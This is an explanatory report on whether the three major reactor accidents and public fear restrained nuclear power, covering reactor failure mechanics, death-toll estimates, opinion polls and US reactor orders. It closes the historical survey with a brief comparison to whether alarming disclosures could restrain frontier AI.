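# Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima: when public fear restrains a technology, and whether it could restrain AI

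## The three accidents and the record of reactor building

Nuclear power is electricity generated with heat from splitting atoms. It supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity, half its share of thirty years ago. The decline is usually attributed to three accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Afterwards some countries stopped buying reactors, some passed laws to close the ones they had, and some went on building. That makes nuclear power a natural test case for restraint, which here means building or using less of a technology than its economics and the available skills would allow, because of concern about its dangers. It is harder than it looks to judge how much of the restraint came from the accidents, partly because they differed so much from one another.

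### How a reactor works and how it fails

A nuclear power reactor boils water to generate electricity. Its core holds long, thin rods of uranium fuel. When uranium atoms split, they release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Control rods regulate the rate of this reaction by absorbing neutrons. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat out of the core. The heat makes steam, which spins a turbine connected to a generator.

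Pushing the control rods all the way in stops the splitting within seconds, but the fuel stays hot because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. This decay heat is roughly 6 percent of full power at shutdown and still about half a percent a day later. In a large reactor, half a percent is more than ten megawatts, so the plant has to keep cooling the core for days. If the cooling fails, the fuel rods overheat, their metal tubes break open, and the fuel melts, which is called a meltdown. Most Western plants also have a containment building, a gas-tight shell around the reactor meant to hold in whatever escapes from the fuel.

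### What happened in 1979, 1986 and 2011

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on Wednesday, 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes what followed. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to let it off. The valve stuck open, but the control-room instruments showed it closed, so cooling water escaped unnoticed as steam. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators judged it from the level in a neighbouring tank. That level looked high, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core was left uncovered and partly melted.

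Very little radioactivity left the site. On the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, the accident is rated 5. The public heard about it the same day, but the news kept changing. *Three Mile Island* (2004), a day-by-day history, titles its Thursday chapter "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and its Friday chapter "Going to Hell in a Handbasket".

Chernobyl's Unit 4 had no containment building. Robert Gale, a physician who went to Moscow to treat the victims, attributes this in *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026) to the reactor's large size and to a design that also allowed it to make weapons-grade plutonium. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the crew was running a test at low power with safety systems switched off. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a serious flaw: when its cooling water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up instead of dying down.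 Power surged, explosions tore the building open, and the core burned in the open air. The release lasted nine or ten days and spread over more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) reports that 3,110 square kilometres received enough caesium-137 to require evacuation. The accident is rated 7, the top of the scale.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that Soviet authorities waited 36 hours before telling nearby residents about the Chernobyl accident. The authorities told the rest of the world on 28 April, after Swedish air monitors had detected the radiation.

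The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had containment, and their shutdown worked. But the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. The pumps lost power, and decay heat melted three cores. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded, and radioactive material escaped on 12 March. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* reports that the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave and told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. The public thus knew of the emergency almost at once, although the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May.

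Fukushima is also a 7, which hides a real difference in size. *Cesium in Biology, Pancreatic Cancer, and Controversy* collects estimates of the caesium-137 that each accident put into the air: about 85 petabecquerels from Chernobyl and between 12 and 41 from Fukushima. (A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.)

### Counting the dead

High doses of radiation kill within weeks or months, and doctors can identify the victims. Low doses slightly raise a person's chance of cancer decades later, but no test can show whether a reactor caused a particular cancer. Researchers therefore calculate these deaths by adding up everyone's dose, in sieverts, and multiplying the total by a risk per sievert. This method assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* gives the standard risk figure, from the International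 Commission on Radiological Protection, as 5 percent per sievert, and calls the assumption prudent for planning.

The NRC estimates that the Three Mile Island accident gave some 2 million people an average extra dose of about 1 millirem each, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. That adds up to 20 sieverts, and at a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, the method gives one expected death. Nobody could detect one extra death among 2 million people, and the follow-up studies found no effects on health.

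Estimates of the death toll vary most for Chernobyl. Gale counts 32 early deaths, three from the explosion and 29 among the more than 200 people who received high doses. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) announced the findings of the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. It reported that fewer than 50 deaths had been directly attributed to radiation almost twenty years after the accident. Thyroid cancer also became epidemic among people who had been children or adolescents in 1986, many of whom had drunk milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, counted more than 6,000 cases between 1991 and 2005, the UN Information Service reported. Nearly all the patients survived, with counts of those who died ranging from nine to fifteen. UNSCEAR found no other evidence of radiation harm in the general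 public of the three countries.

Predictions of later cancer deaths are much higher. The Forum predicted up to 4,000 deaths among about 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. Its press release opened with that number as the total for the whole accident, and critics objected at once. openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* called the opening claim untrue, and Greenpeace's *Whitewashing Chernobyl's impacts* accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a member of the Forum, of hiding the scale of the disaster. The objection to the opening claim was reasonable. A fuller WHO study the next year predicted up to 9,000 deaths, as UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* (2006) reported. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), from IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, gives a central estimate of about 16,000 deaths for all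 of Europe, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000.

The radiation biologist Ian Fairlie gives a still higher figure of 40,000 deaths, which the anti-nuclear network WISE International has publicised. Fairlie started from a total European dose of 400,000 sieverts and used a risk of 10 percent per sievert. With the standard 5 percent, the same dose gives 20,000 deaths, not far from IARC's central estimate. Most of the difference between 4,000 and 40,000 therefore comes from how many people each estimate includes and which risk factor it uses, and much less from disagreement about what happened at the plant. Gale is right to call such predictions fundamentally unverifiable, because even among the 600,000 most exposed people, the Forum expected radiation to raise cancer deaths by only about 3 percent.

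An estimate of 985,000 Chernobyl deaths by 2004 does not belong in the same range as the others. It comes from a book publicised by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear in a press release, *Chernobyl Reactor Explosion Effects Greater than Claimed, Especially for Children* (2010). More than three quarters of those deaths would have had to occur outside European Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, the areas with the worst contamination.

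Relocation itself also harmed people. Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people right after the accident and about 350,000 in all, and the Forum concluded that the later relocations did little to reduce radiation exposure. It called the damage to mental health the largest public health problem caused by the accident. It did not give a count of deaths from relocation.

Such counts exist for Fukushima, and they far exceed the radiation toll. Gale describes the predicted cancers as few, if any, and Japan has attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker with cancer, though the attribution is disputed. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. According to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the move, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, and nearly 1,500 evacuees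 over 65 died within about a year from the strain of their changed living conditions. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* cites a study of 1,215 elderly people in care facilities, in which those who left at the time of the disaster had 3.37 times the death risk of those who stayed. The margin of error is wide, from 1.66 to 6.81, but even the low end means a 66% higher risk.

The totals call for some caution. In Japan, a "disaster-related death" is a legal category that entitles the family to a payment, and *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* reports that local committees certify such deaths without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation. The hospital deaths are more certain. Immediately after evacuation, 43 patients from three hospitals died, and 17 more died within three months. The figures support the conclusion that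 moving very frail people in a hurry, with no plan for their care, killed far more of them than the radiation was likely to. They do not show that everyone should have stayed.

### Reactors running, then and now

Makarin and colleagues count 363 reactors running worldwide in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. Democracies had 294 of them, including 90 in the United States, 43 in France and 38 in Britain. Scientific American reports that about 20 new reactors came online each year in the 15 years before Chernobyl, and that five years after the accident the average had fallen to four a year.

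The total kept rising slowly and peaked at 438 in 2002. That figure comes from the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026*, an annual survey, as cited in Green (2026), *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. Green campaigns against nuclear power, which may color his wording, but the counts are in line with the industry's own. On 1 July 2026, 411 reactors were operating in 31 countries and another 30 were in long-term outage, 18 of them in Japan.

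Other published totals are higher, mostly because of Japan's idle reactors. The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* listed 417 reactors running and 21 suspended in July 2026. The industry's count, in the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*, is 443 "operable" reactors, including 33 in Japan. The IAEA's January figures show only 14 of those 33 in operation. When idle units are included, the three totals are within five reactors of each other.

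The number of reactors barely changed between 2005 and 2024, as owners retired 106 and started up 102, but total capacity grew by about 21 gigawatts because the new reactors were bigger. The world's reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2025. Generation from other sources together grew faster, so the nuclear share fell from 17.5 percent in 1996 to 8.8 percent.

Makarin and colleagues find a sharp break in reactor growth at Chernobyl. In the fifteen countries that were democracies in 1985, yearly growth in operating reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country after the accident, depending on the statistical controls. In the nineteen other countries, it fell by at most 0.3. They take this as a sign that the accident slowed reactor growth through democratic politics.

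Chernobyl may not explain the drop in reactor startups, though, because a utility usually orders a reactor, meaning it signs a contract to buy one, years before the plant produces any power. The number of reactors that started up in 1984 or 1987 depended on decisions made in the 1970s. Fear in 1986 could make a utility abandon a half-built plant or close an old one, but it could not have caused a lack of orders years earlier. Some 234 reactors were under construction in 1979, compared with 73 today, and that many would have produced a burst of openings in the early 1980s and a drop afterwards even if Unit 4 had run safely. Scientific American also names high construction costs and slower growth in demand as causes in the same years. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have covered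 actual average consumption. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes from the accident, so the break in the curve is only a reason to look at decisions country by country.

### Four outcomes

"Nuclear power stopped after the accidents" runs together at least four different things.

In the United States, new reactor orders all but stopped without a national ban. Companies worldwide have abandoned 90 reactors during construction since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States, according to Makarin and colleagues. The country had 90 reactors running in 1985 and has 94 now, and the World Nuclear Association lists none under construction. There is serious doubt that Three Mile Island had much to do with this, since orders were already falling before the accident in 1979.

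A moratorium is a temporary or open-ended stop on new licences or construction that leaves existing plants running. Swiss voters chose a ten-year moratorium in 1990. A moratorium can also end with existing plants closing. Italy halted its programme after a referendum in 1987, as the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* recounts, and ended up permanently closing all four of its reactors.

A phase-out goes further and legally commits a country to close its existing reactors by set dates or after they have generated a set amount of electricity. Germany, the best-known case, closed its last three plants on 15 April 2023, according to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation. Taiwan finished its phase-out in 2025 and has since taken the first steps towards a possible reversal, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

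The remaining outcome is continued building under stricter safety rules, as in China, Russia and France. *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, 2026) reports that Russia kept eight RBMKs, the Chernobyl type, in service with modifications. France grew from 43 reactors in 1985 to 57. It has none under construction now, and six are on order only in the sense that its president announced them in 2022.

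Some countries are hard to classify. Japan passed no phase-out law, yet it idled its reactors after Fukushima and had restarted only 15 by April 2026. Britain went from 38 reactors to nine with no law requiring it, because old plants reached the end of their lives and almost nothing replaced them. It is now building two reactors.

The restraints that looked strictest at the time were not always the ones that lasted. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Germany's phase-out has held, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz says he regrets it and calls it irreversible because the operators are too far along with demolition. The American halt lasted for decades without a national ban.

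Some people expect a warning about AI to produce restraint. They usually have in mind a disclosure, in which the public learns through a leak, a whistleblower, a company report or an incident that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, is dangerous. If fear alone kept reactors from being built, a frightening enough disclosure might restrain AI too. If the restraint lasted only where reactors were also slow and expensive to build, or where somebody had already demolished them, the effect on AI would depend largely on whether it faces comparable obstacles.

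## How the accidents changed public fear

Many Americans already feared reactors before Three Mile Island, and the accident made more of them afraid, although it had no detectable victims. To judge whether the accidents restrained nuclear power, we need to know how much fear they added and how long it lasted. In most countries with good surveys, the accidents added less fear than their reputation suggests, with Japan the clear exception.

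### Why people rated nuclear power so dangerous

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, asked several groups to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. According to their paper *Rating the Risks*, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, ahead of handguns and motorcycles. Members of a service club ranked it eighth, and experts on risk rated it much lower. These were not national samples, so the ranks are a poor guide to what the country thought, and the study's findings about what shaped them are more useful.

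The experts' scores followed each activity's yearly deaths so closely that they seem to have equated risk with yearly deaths. The other groups' scores followed deaths only loosely, and the prospect of a disaster explains much of the gap for nuclear power. The researchers also asked how many more people each activity would kill in a disastrous year than in an average one. More than a quarter of the answers for nuclear power implied 100,000 deaths or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the official American estimate of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year.

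Participants then rated the same hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people faced the danger voluntarily and whether they could control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, did not. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain them, and found that two were enough. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, calls them dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risks are dangers that people judge to be catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on them, and fear more than their death counts would suggest. Unknown risks are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions.

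The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly from the ratings of dread and deadliness and the guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. This doesn't show that dread causes people to judge a technology risky, because someone who already thinks reactors are dangerous may call them dreadful for that reason.

Unfamiliarity matters because people use an accident to guess what else could go wrong. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, call what an accident suggests about future risks its signal value. A small reactor accident can alarm a whole country if people conclude that the operators don't understand the reactor, while a train wreck that kills many people can alarm few beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand how trains crash.

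Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, reports that 50 to 75 percent of respondents in 1979, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that the Three Mile Island accident was a freak event. In the Washington area, 20 percent thought a "much worse" accident very likely and another 32 percent somewhat likely.

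### How the warning spread

Kasperson and colleagues also tried to explain why some warnings grow stronger as they spread and others fade. News of a danger passes through scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and circles of friends, which they call stations. Each station passes on part of the message and adds an interpretation. The message tends to grow stronger when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, the presentation is dramatic, or the subject calls up a powerful symbol. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new regulation or distrust of other technologies, which can start the process again.

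Stations can also weaken a signal. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt are well-documented dangers that caused little alarm. Because a station can either strengthen or weaken a signal, almost any outcome fits the framework after the fact, and Kasperson and colleagues present it as still needing testing. It is more useful for suggesting where to look for influences on public fear than for predicting which accident will frighten people.

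For nuclear power, the symbol was the bomb. Promoters had spent two decades separating the "peaceful atom" from the weapon, but that separation broke down in the 1970s, as the historian Del Pero (2015) describes in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Two years later Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, warned that by 1990 reactors in developing countries would produce enough plutonium for 3,000 Hiroshima-sized bombs a year. During the Three Mile Island crisis, the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite brought the bomb to mind even as he reassured viewers, telling them that experts had ruled out an atomic explosion but that a massive release of radioactivity was possible.

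Del Pero also stresses that Americans had lost much of their faith in experts and politicians by then. The film *The China Syndrome*, released twelve days before the accident, fit that distrust. It is about a cover-up of safety faults at a nuclear plant, and one character warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The film must have given viewers a ready-made way to understand the news from Harrisburg. How much fear it added is unknown, because the accident followed too soon for polls to separate the film's effect from the accident's.

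The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, then played down the accident and gave inconsistent explanations, rather like the company in the film. *Nuclear Power on Trial* (Post, 1979), a case study written for a State Department seminar within weeks of the accident, recounts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission contradicted the industry's reassurances almost as soon as spokesmen gave them. The commission also caused alarm when its staff feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. The fear was mistaken, since the vessel contained no oxygen for the hydrogen to burn with, but by then the report had spread worldwide. Around 150,000 people left the area, although authorities had advised only about 3,500 to leave.

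In the polls that Resources for the Future reviewed, majorities consistently said Metropolitan Edison had hidden the danger. A quarter of respondents in one national poll said the press had greatly exaggerated it. The anti-nuclear movement gained less support than campaigners had hoped. Three months after the accident, only 4 percent more of the public sympathised with the movement than a year earlier.

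The Soviet government was slow to release information about Chernobyl, and Western newspapers filled the gap with headlines such as "Thousands Dead!", which Kasperson and colleagues cite as an example of dramatisation. The early death toll was about thirty. In Japan, Tokyo Electric Power was slow to admit the Fukushima meltdowns, and in a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 88 percent of Japanese disapproved of how the company had handled the disaster. In all three accidents, the operator or government gave people good reason to doubt its next reassurance.

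### Opinion after 1979 and 1986

For years the pollster Louis Harris had asked Americans whether they were for or against building more reactors. Resources for the Future reports that supporters led by 26 percentage points before Three Mile Island and by 1 point shortly afterwards. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979, then vanished in October and November, around the time the presidential commission on the accident reported. In January 1980 it was 12 points, so about half of the lost lead had returned within nine months.

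Beliefs about safety hardly changed. In October 1978, 64 percent of Americans told Harris pollsters that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, and 67 percent did the week after the Three Mile Island accident. The share who called them "not so safe" rose by two points, to 30 percent. Perhaps people who already had doubts became more willing to act on them, or perhaps "somewhat safe" was vague enough that people could still choose it after a partial meltdown.

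The wording of poll questions affected opposition to new plants more than the accident did. Resources for the Future compared twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety and found that opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. In polls from the same year, between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary moratorium until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent objected to further licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

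Local plants were always less popular than nuclear power in general. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* reports that 45 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area in June 1976, 60 percent in April 1979 and 73 percent in June 1986, and links the rise to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The link to Three Mile Island is doubtful, because most of the 15-point rise between 1976 and 1979 probably came before the accident. Harris had already found 56 percent opposed to a plant in their community in October 1978, five months before the accident, and the answers had barely changed when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question just after it.

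In another Gallup question, the share of Americans who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent just after Three Mile Island, fell to 55 percent in 1980, and was back at 66 percent just after Chernobyl. The effect of Three Mile Island seems to have partly worn off before Chernobyl caused a second rise, although the last two readings are six years apart.

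The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who spent years studying American opinion on nuclear power, is credited with two different accounts of Chernobyl's effect on it. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he writes that Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent and that Chernobyl then "crystallized" opposition. In March 1999, 60 percent still opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favour. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports his view that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a consultancy specialising in opinion on nuclear energy, likewise describes only a slight dip in support in 1986 that was gone by autumn. The most likely reading is that most of the American majority against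 new plants formed before Chernobyl, and that the accident helped to harden it.

That majority opposed building plants, which is different from opposing the use of nuclear power. Support for its use fell between 1989 and 1999, a decade without a major reactor accident. Associated Press polling found 55 percent support in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, and 45 percent in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999).

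Finland, which lay under Chernobyl's fallout, has one of Europe's longest polling series on nuclear power. *Ydinvoiman kannatus 1983-2022* (2022), published by the industry's trade association, Finnish Energy, tracks people's general attitude to nuclear power as an energy source in Finnish conditions. In 1983, three years before the accident, people with a negative view already outnumbered those with a positive one, by 38 percent to 24 percent. By 2022, 60 percent were positive and 11 percent negative, so Chernobyl did not prevent one of the largest recoveries in support on record.

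### Opinion after Fukushima

The most widely quoted figures for 2011 come from polls that relied on people's memory of their opinions before the accident. Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011) covered 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April. (Gallup International is not the American firm Gallup.) Its interviewers asked people for their current view of nuclear power and their view before the earthquake. Together Magazine reported from these answers that favourable opinion fell from 57 to 49 percent and opposition rose from 32 to 43 percent. People interviewed so soon after the accident may not have remembered their earlier opinion accurately.

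Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* has a similar weakness. It reported that support fell from 54 to 38 percent, but the 54 percent does not appear to come from an earlier survey. Ipsos' *Global Citizen Reaction to the Fukushima Nuclear Plant Disaster* (2011) gives the full results from 18,787 adults in 24 countries, 61 percent of whom opposed nuclear electricity in May 2011. Asked whether they had held that view previously or had decided recently because of events in Japan, 26 percent of these opponents said they had decided recently. These recent opponents made up 16 percent of the whole sample, exactly the size of the reported drop. If Ipsos calculated the earlier figure by adding them to current supporters, a person who had been undecided or mildly opposed would count as a lost supporter.

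Polls taken both before and after the accident are more reliable evidence. The Japanese figures below come from a review of polls by the researcher Kitada, cited in *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026). The German figures come from the polling firm Infratest, cited in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014). The others come from Finnish Energy's *Opinions on nuclear power in 2025* (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012).

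| Country | Opinion measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Clearly opposed to using nuclear power | 20–30% | 70% (months later) |
| Germany | In favour of a complete phase-out | 62% (August 2010) | 71% (14 March 2011) |
| Finland | Fully or mainly positive | 47% (January 2011) | 42% (March 2012) |
| United States | In favour of using nuclear energy | 57% (early March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) |

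The American sample was 1,024 adults, with a margin of error of four points, so the survey could have missed a small shift. It could also have missed a larger one that came and went within the year. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), a survey of 23,231 people in 23 countries that summer, also highlighted how little the public had reacted in the United States and Britain.

Japanese opinion turned against nuclear power gradually after Fukushima. Just after the accident, Pew found that 44 percent of people in Japan wanted less nuclear power and 46 percent wanted to keep it at the same level. A year later, 70 percent wanted less. The explosions had been on television from the start, so the later shift probably owes more to what people learned afterwards about the meltdowns, the evacuation and the plant's operator.

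The best test of cause and effect comes from Germany, where the Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same people every year. Goebel and colleagues studied 10,089 people interviewed in both 2010 and 2011. About half of the 2011 interviews took place before the Fukushima accident on 11 March and half after, for reasons unrelated to Japan, so comparing how the two groups' answers changed from 2010 gives a fair measure of the accident's effect. The share of people "very concerned" about environmental protection, normally about 30 percent, rose by roughly a fifth after the accident. It fell by about the same amount after the government announced its phase-out bill on 30 May.

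Goebel and colleagues conclude that the law helped to calm people. They may be right, but worry had begun to fall about six weeks after the accident, well before the bill, and it is hard to tell how much of the decline would have happened without the law. They point out that worry also rose in Switzerland and did not subside that year, but the Swiss government also chose that spring to phase out nuclear power, which weakens the comparison. The panel question was also about the environment, not reactors. On nuclear power itself, the Infratest figures show that support for a phase-out rose nine points from what was already a majority of Germans.

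### How long the shifts lasted

In Finland, the modest dip in support in 2012 lasted longer than the large swing in German worry. The share of Finns with a positive view of nuclear power stayed around 40 percent until 2018 and did not pass its January 2011 level until 2019. It reached 68 percent in April 2025. Finnish Energy's *Nuclear power remains popular in Finland* (2026) reports 66 percent positive and 8 percent negative among 1,045 respondents in April 2026. The two latest surveys used an online-style panel instead of telephone interviews, which may explain a few points of the increase since 2018, but not a gain of more than twenty.

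The timing of the decline in American support for nuclear power does not fit the common view that it was a delayed reaction to Fukushima. Gallup's figure had already fallen from 62 percent in 2010 to 57 percent in March 2011, before the earthquake. The 2010 figure was also unusually high. Riffkin (2015), in *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%*, notes that Gallup took that reading shortly after President Obama announced loan guarantees for two new reactors. Support was still 57 percent in March 2012, then fell to 51 percent by 2015 and 44 percent in 2016.

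Americans' doubts about nuclear safety grew after 2012 without a new accident, for whatever reason. Between 56 and 58 percent thought nuclear plants were safe in the polls up to 2012, but only 47 percent did by March 2019 (Gallup, 2019). Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, therefore goes too far in arguing that fear did not cause the majority opposition because no major accident had happened since 2011. Riffkin instead blames cheap petrol, which had made Americans worry less about energy.

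Support has since recovered almost completely. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts it at 61 percent in March 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that about six in ten adults favour more plants, up from 43 percent in 2020. In March 2026, a record 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*.

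Reluctance to live near a reactor has faded less. In the same 2026 survey, forty years after Chernobyl, 53 percent still opposed a plant in their area and 45 percent favoured one. That is the lowest opposition in six readings since 2001, and well below the seven in ten who oppose a local AI data centre, according to Gallup.

Much of the recovery seems to come from the need for energy. Bisconti Research (2026) finds that Americans who consider energy a serious problem are more favourable to nuclear power, and 87 percent expect it to be important in meeting the country's electricity needs. People can still think a technology is dangerous but want more of it when the alternatives look worse.

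### Was the fear out of proportion?

People who call the fear irrational compare deaths per unit of electricity. Common estimates for coal are around 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s, so even the 40,000 deaths that Ian Fairlie predicts from Chernobyl would come to 0.4 per terawatt-hour. On this measure, a country that burns coal out of fear of reactors is choosing a far more dangerous option. Many of Slovic's participants also guessed that nuclear power would cause 100,000 deaths in a bad year, which is far above any credible estimate for the worst accident so far.

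Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that the public distorts. They argue that multiplying deaths by probability leaves out things people reasonably care about: whether they agreed to the danger, whether its burdens fall fairly, and whether the institutions in charge can manage it. A family living beside a reactor, for example, may not have chosen the risk as a smoker has. An average over past decades also gives little reassurance to people who mainly fear a rare catastrophe, because an unsafe technology could go that long without one by luck. Resources for the Future found that Three Mile Island reassured some people, because the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while others thought only luck had prevented a disaster.

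The experts' numbers were less reliable than they looked. In January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed a critique of the Reactor Safety Study, the source of the two-million-to-one odds. Deaths per terawatt-hour also leave out harms such as the loss of a home. The people who accused Metropolitan Edison of concealment were judging the company's conduct, and they were largely right about it.

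Even so, the belief that reactors kill more people than coal does is false. A better defence of the public is that it was wrong about the size of the danger but often right to distrust the people managing it. How much extra weight an imposed or poorly understood danger deserves is a question of values, which more data on deaths won't settle. But anyone who gives it extra weight should also count the harm caused by the fear itself. Kasperson and colleagues point out that after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although starting up and shutting down are the riskiest phases of operation. The deaths from the Fukushima evacuation should be counted too.

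## Whether Three Mile Island ended reactor orders in the United States

Reactor orders in the United States collapsed about five years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, although the accident is often said to have stopped nuclear construction there. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. The accident had more effect on reactors that utilities had already ordered but not finished.

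### Orders and cancellations by year

The figures below come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003* of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy. The EIA counts an order when the buyer orders the reactor and the equipment that makes its steam. It calls a reactor operable once it has a full-power licence.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Operable reactors at year's end |
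|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 78 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 101 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 112 |

Other lists differ by a few reactors. For example, the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 41 orders in 1973, and the NRC's *Plant Cancellations* leaves out reactors whose owners never filed a formal licence application.

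Utilities ordered an average of 36 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974 and about three a year from 1975 to 1978, so roughly 90 percent of the fall came before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, point out that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The last order that led to a working plant therefore came more than five years before the accident.

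By the end of 1978 utilities had also cancelled 53 reactors, or 43 percent of the 124 they would cancel by 2003. Hultman and Koomey's article *Three Mile Island* (2013) gives a similar share, 40 percent, for 1960 to 2010. Utilities had deferred 70 reactors by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

### Why the number of reactors kept rising

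The number of operating reactors keeps rising long after orders stop, because reactors take years to license and build. One ordered in 1973 that takes twelve years opens in 1985. The United States had 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 at the end of 1990, and the electricity they produced more than doubled in between. This growth does not show that the accident did the industry no harm.

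Because of this lag, authors can date the halt to different years. The American Nuclear Society's account of the deferrals points to 1974. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, dates the end of orders to 1979, the first year without one. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) also choose 1979 in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, noting that the NRC issued no construction permits after that year and licensed no new plant until 2012. Makarin and colleagues count operating reactors and find the break at Chernobyl in 1986.

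These sources measure different stages of the same process. Orders are the best guide to whether fear stopped utilities from choosing nuclear power, because they show when utilities made the choice.

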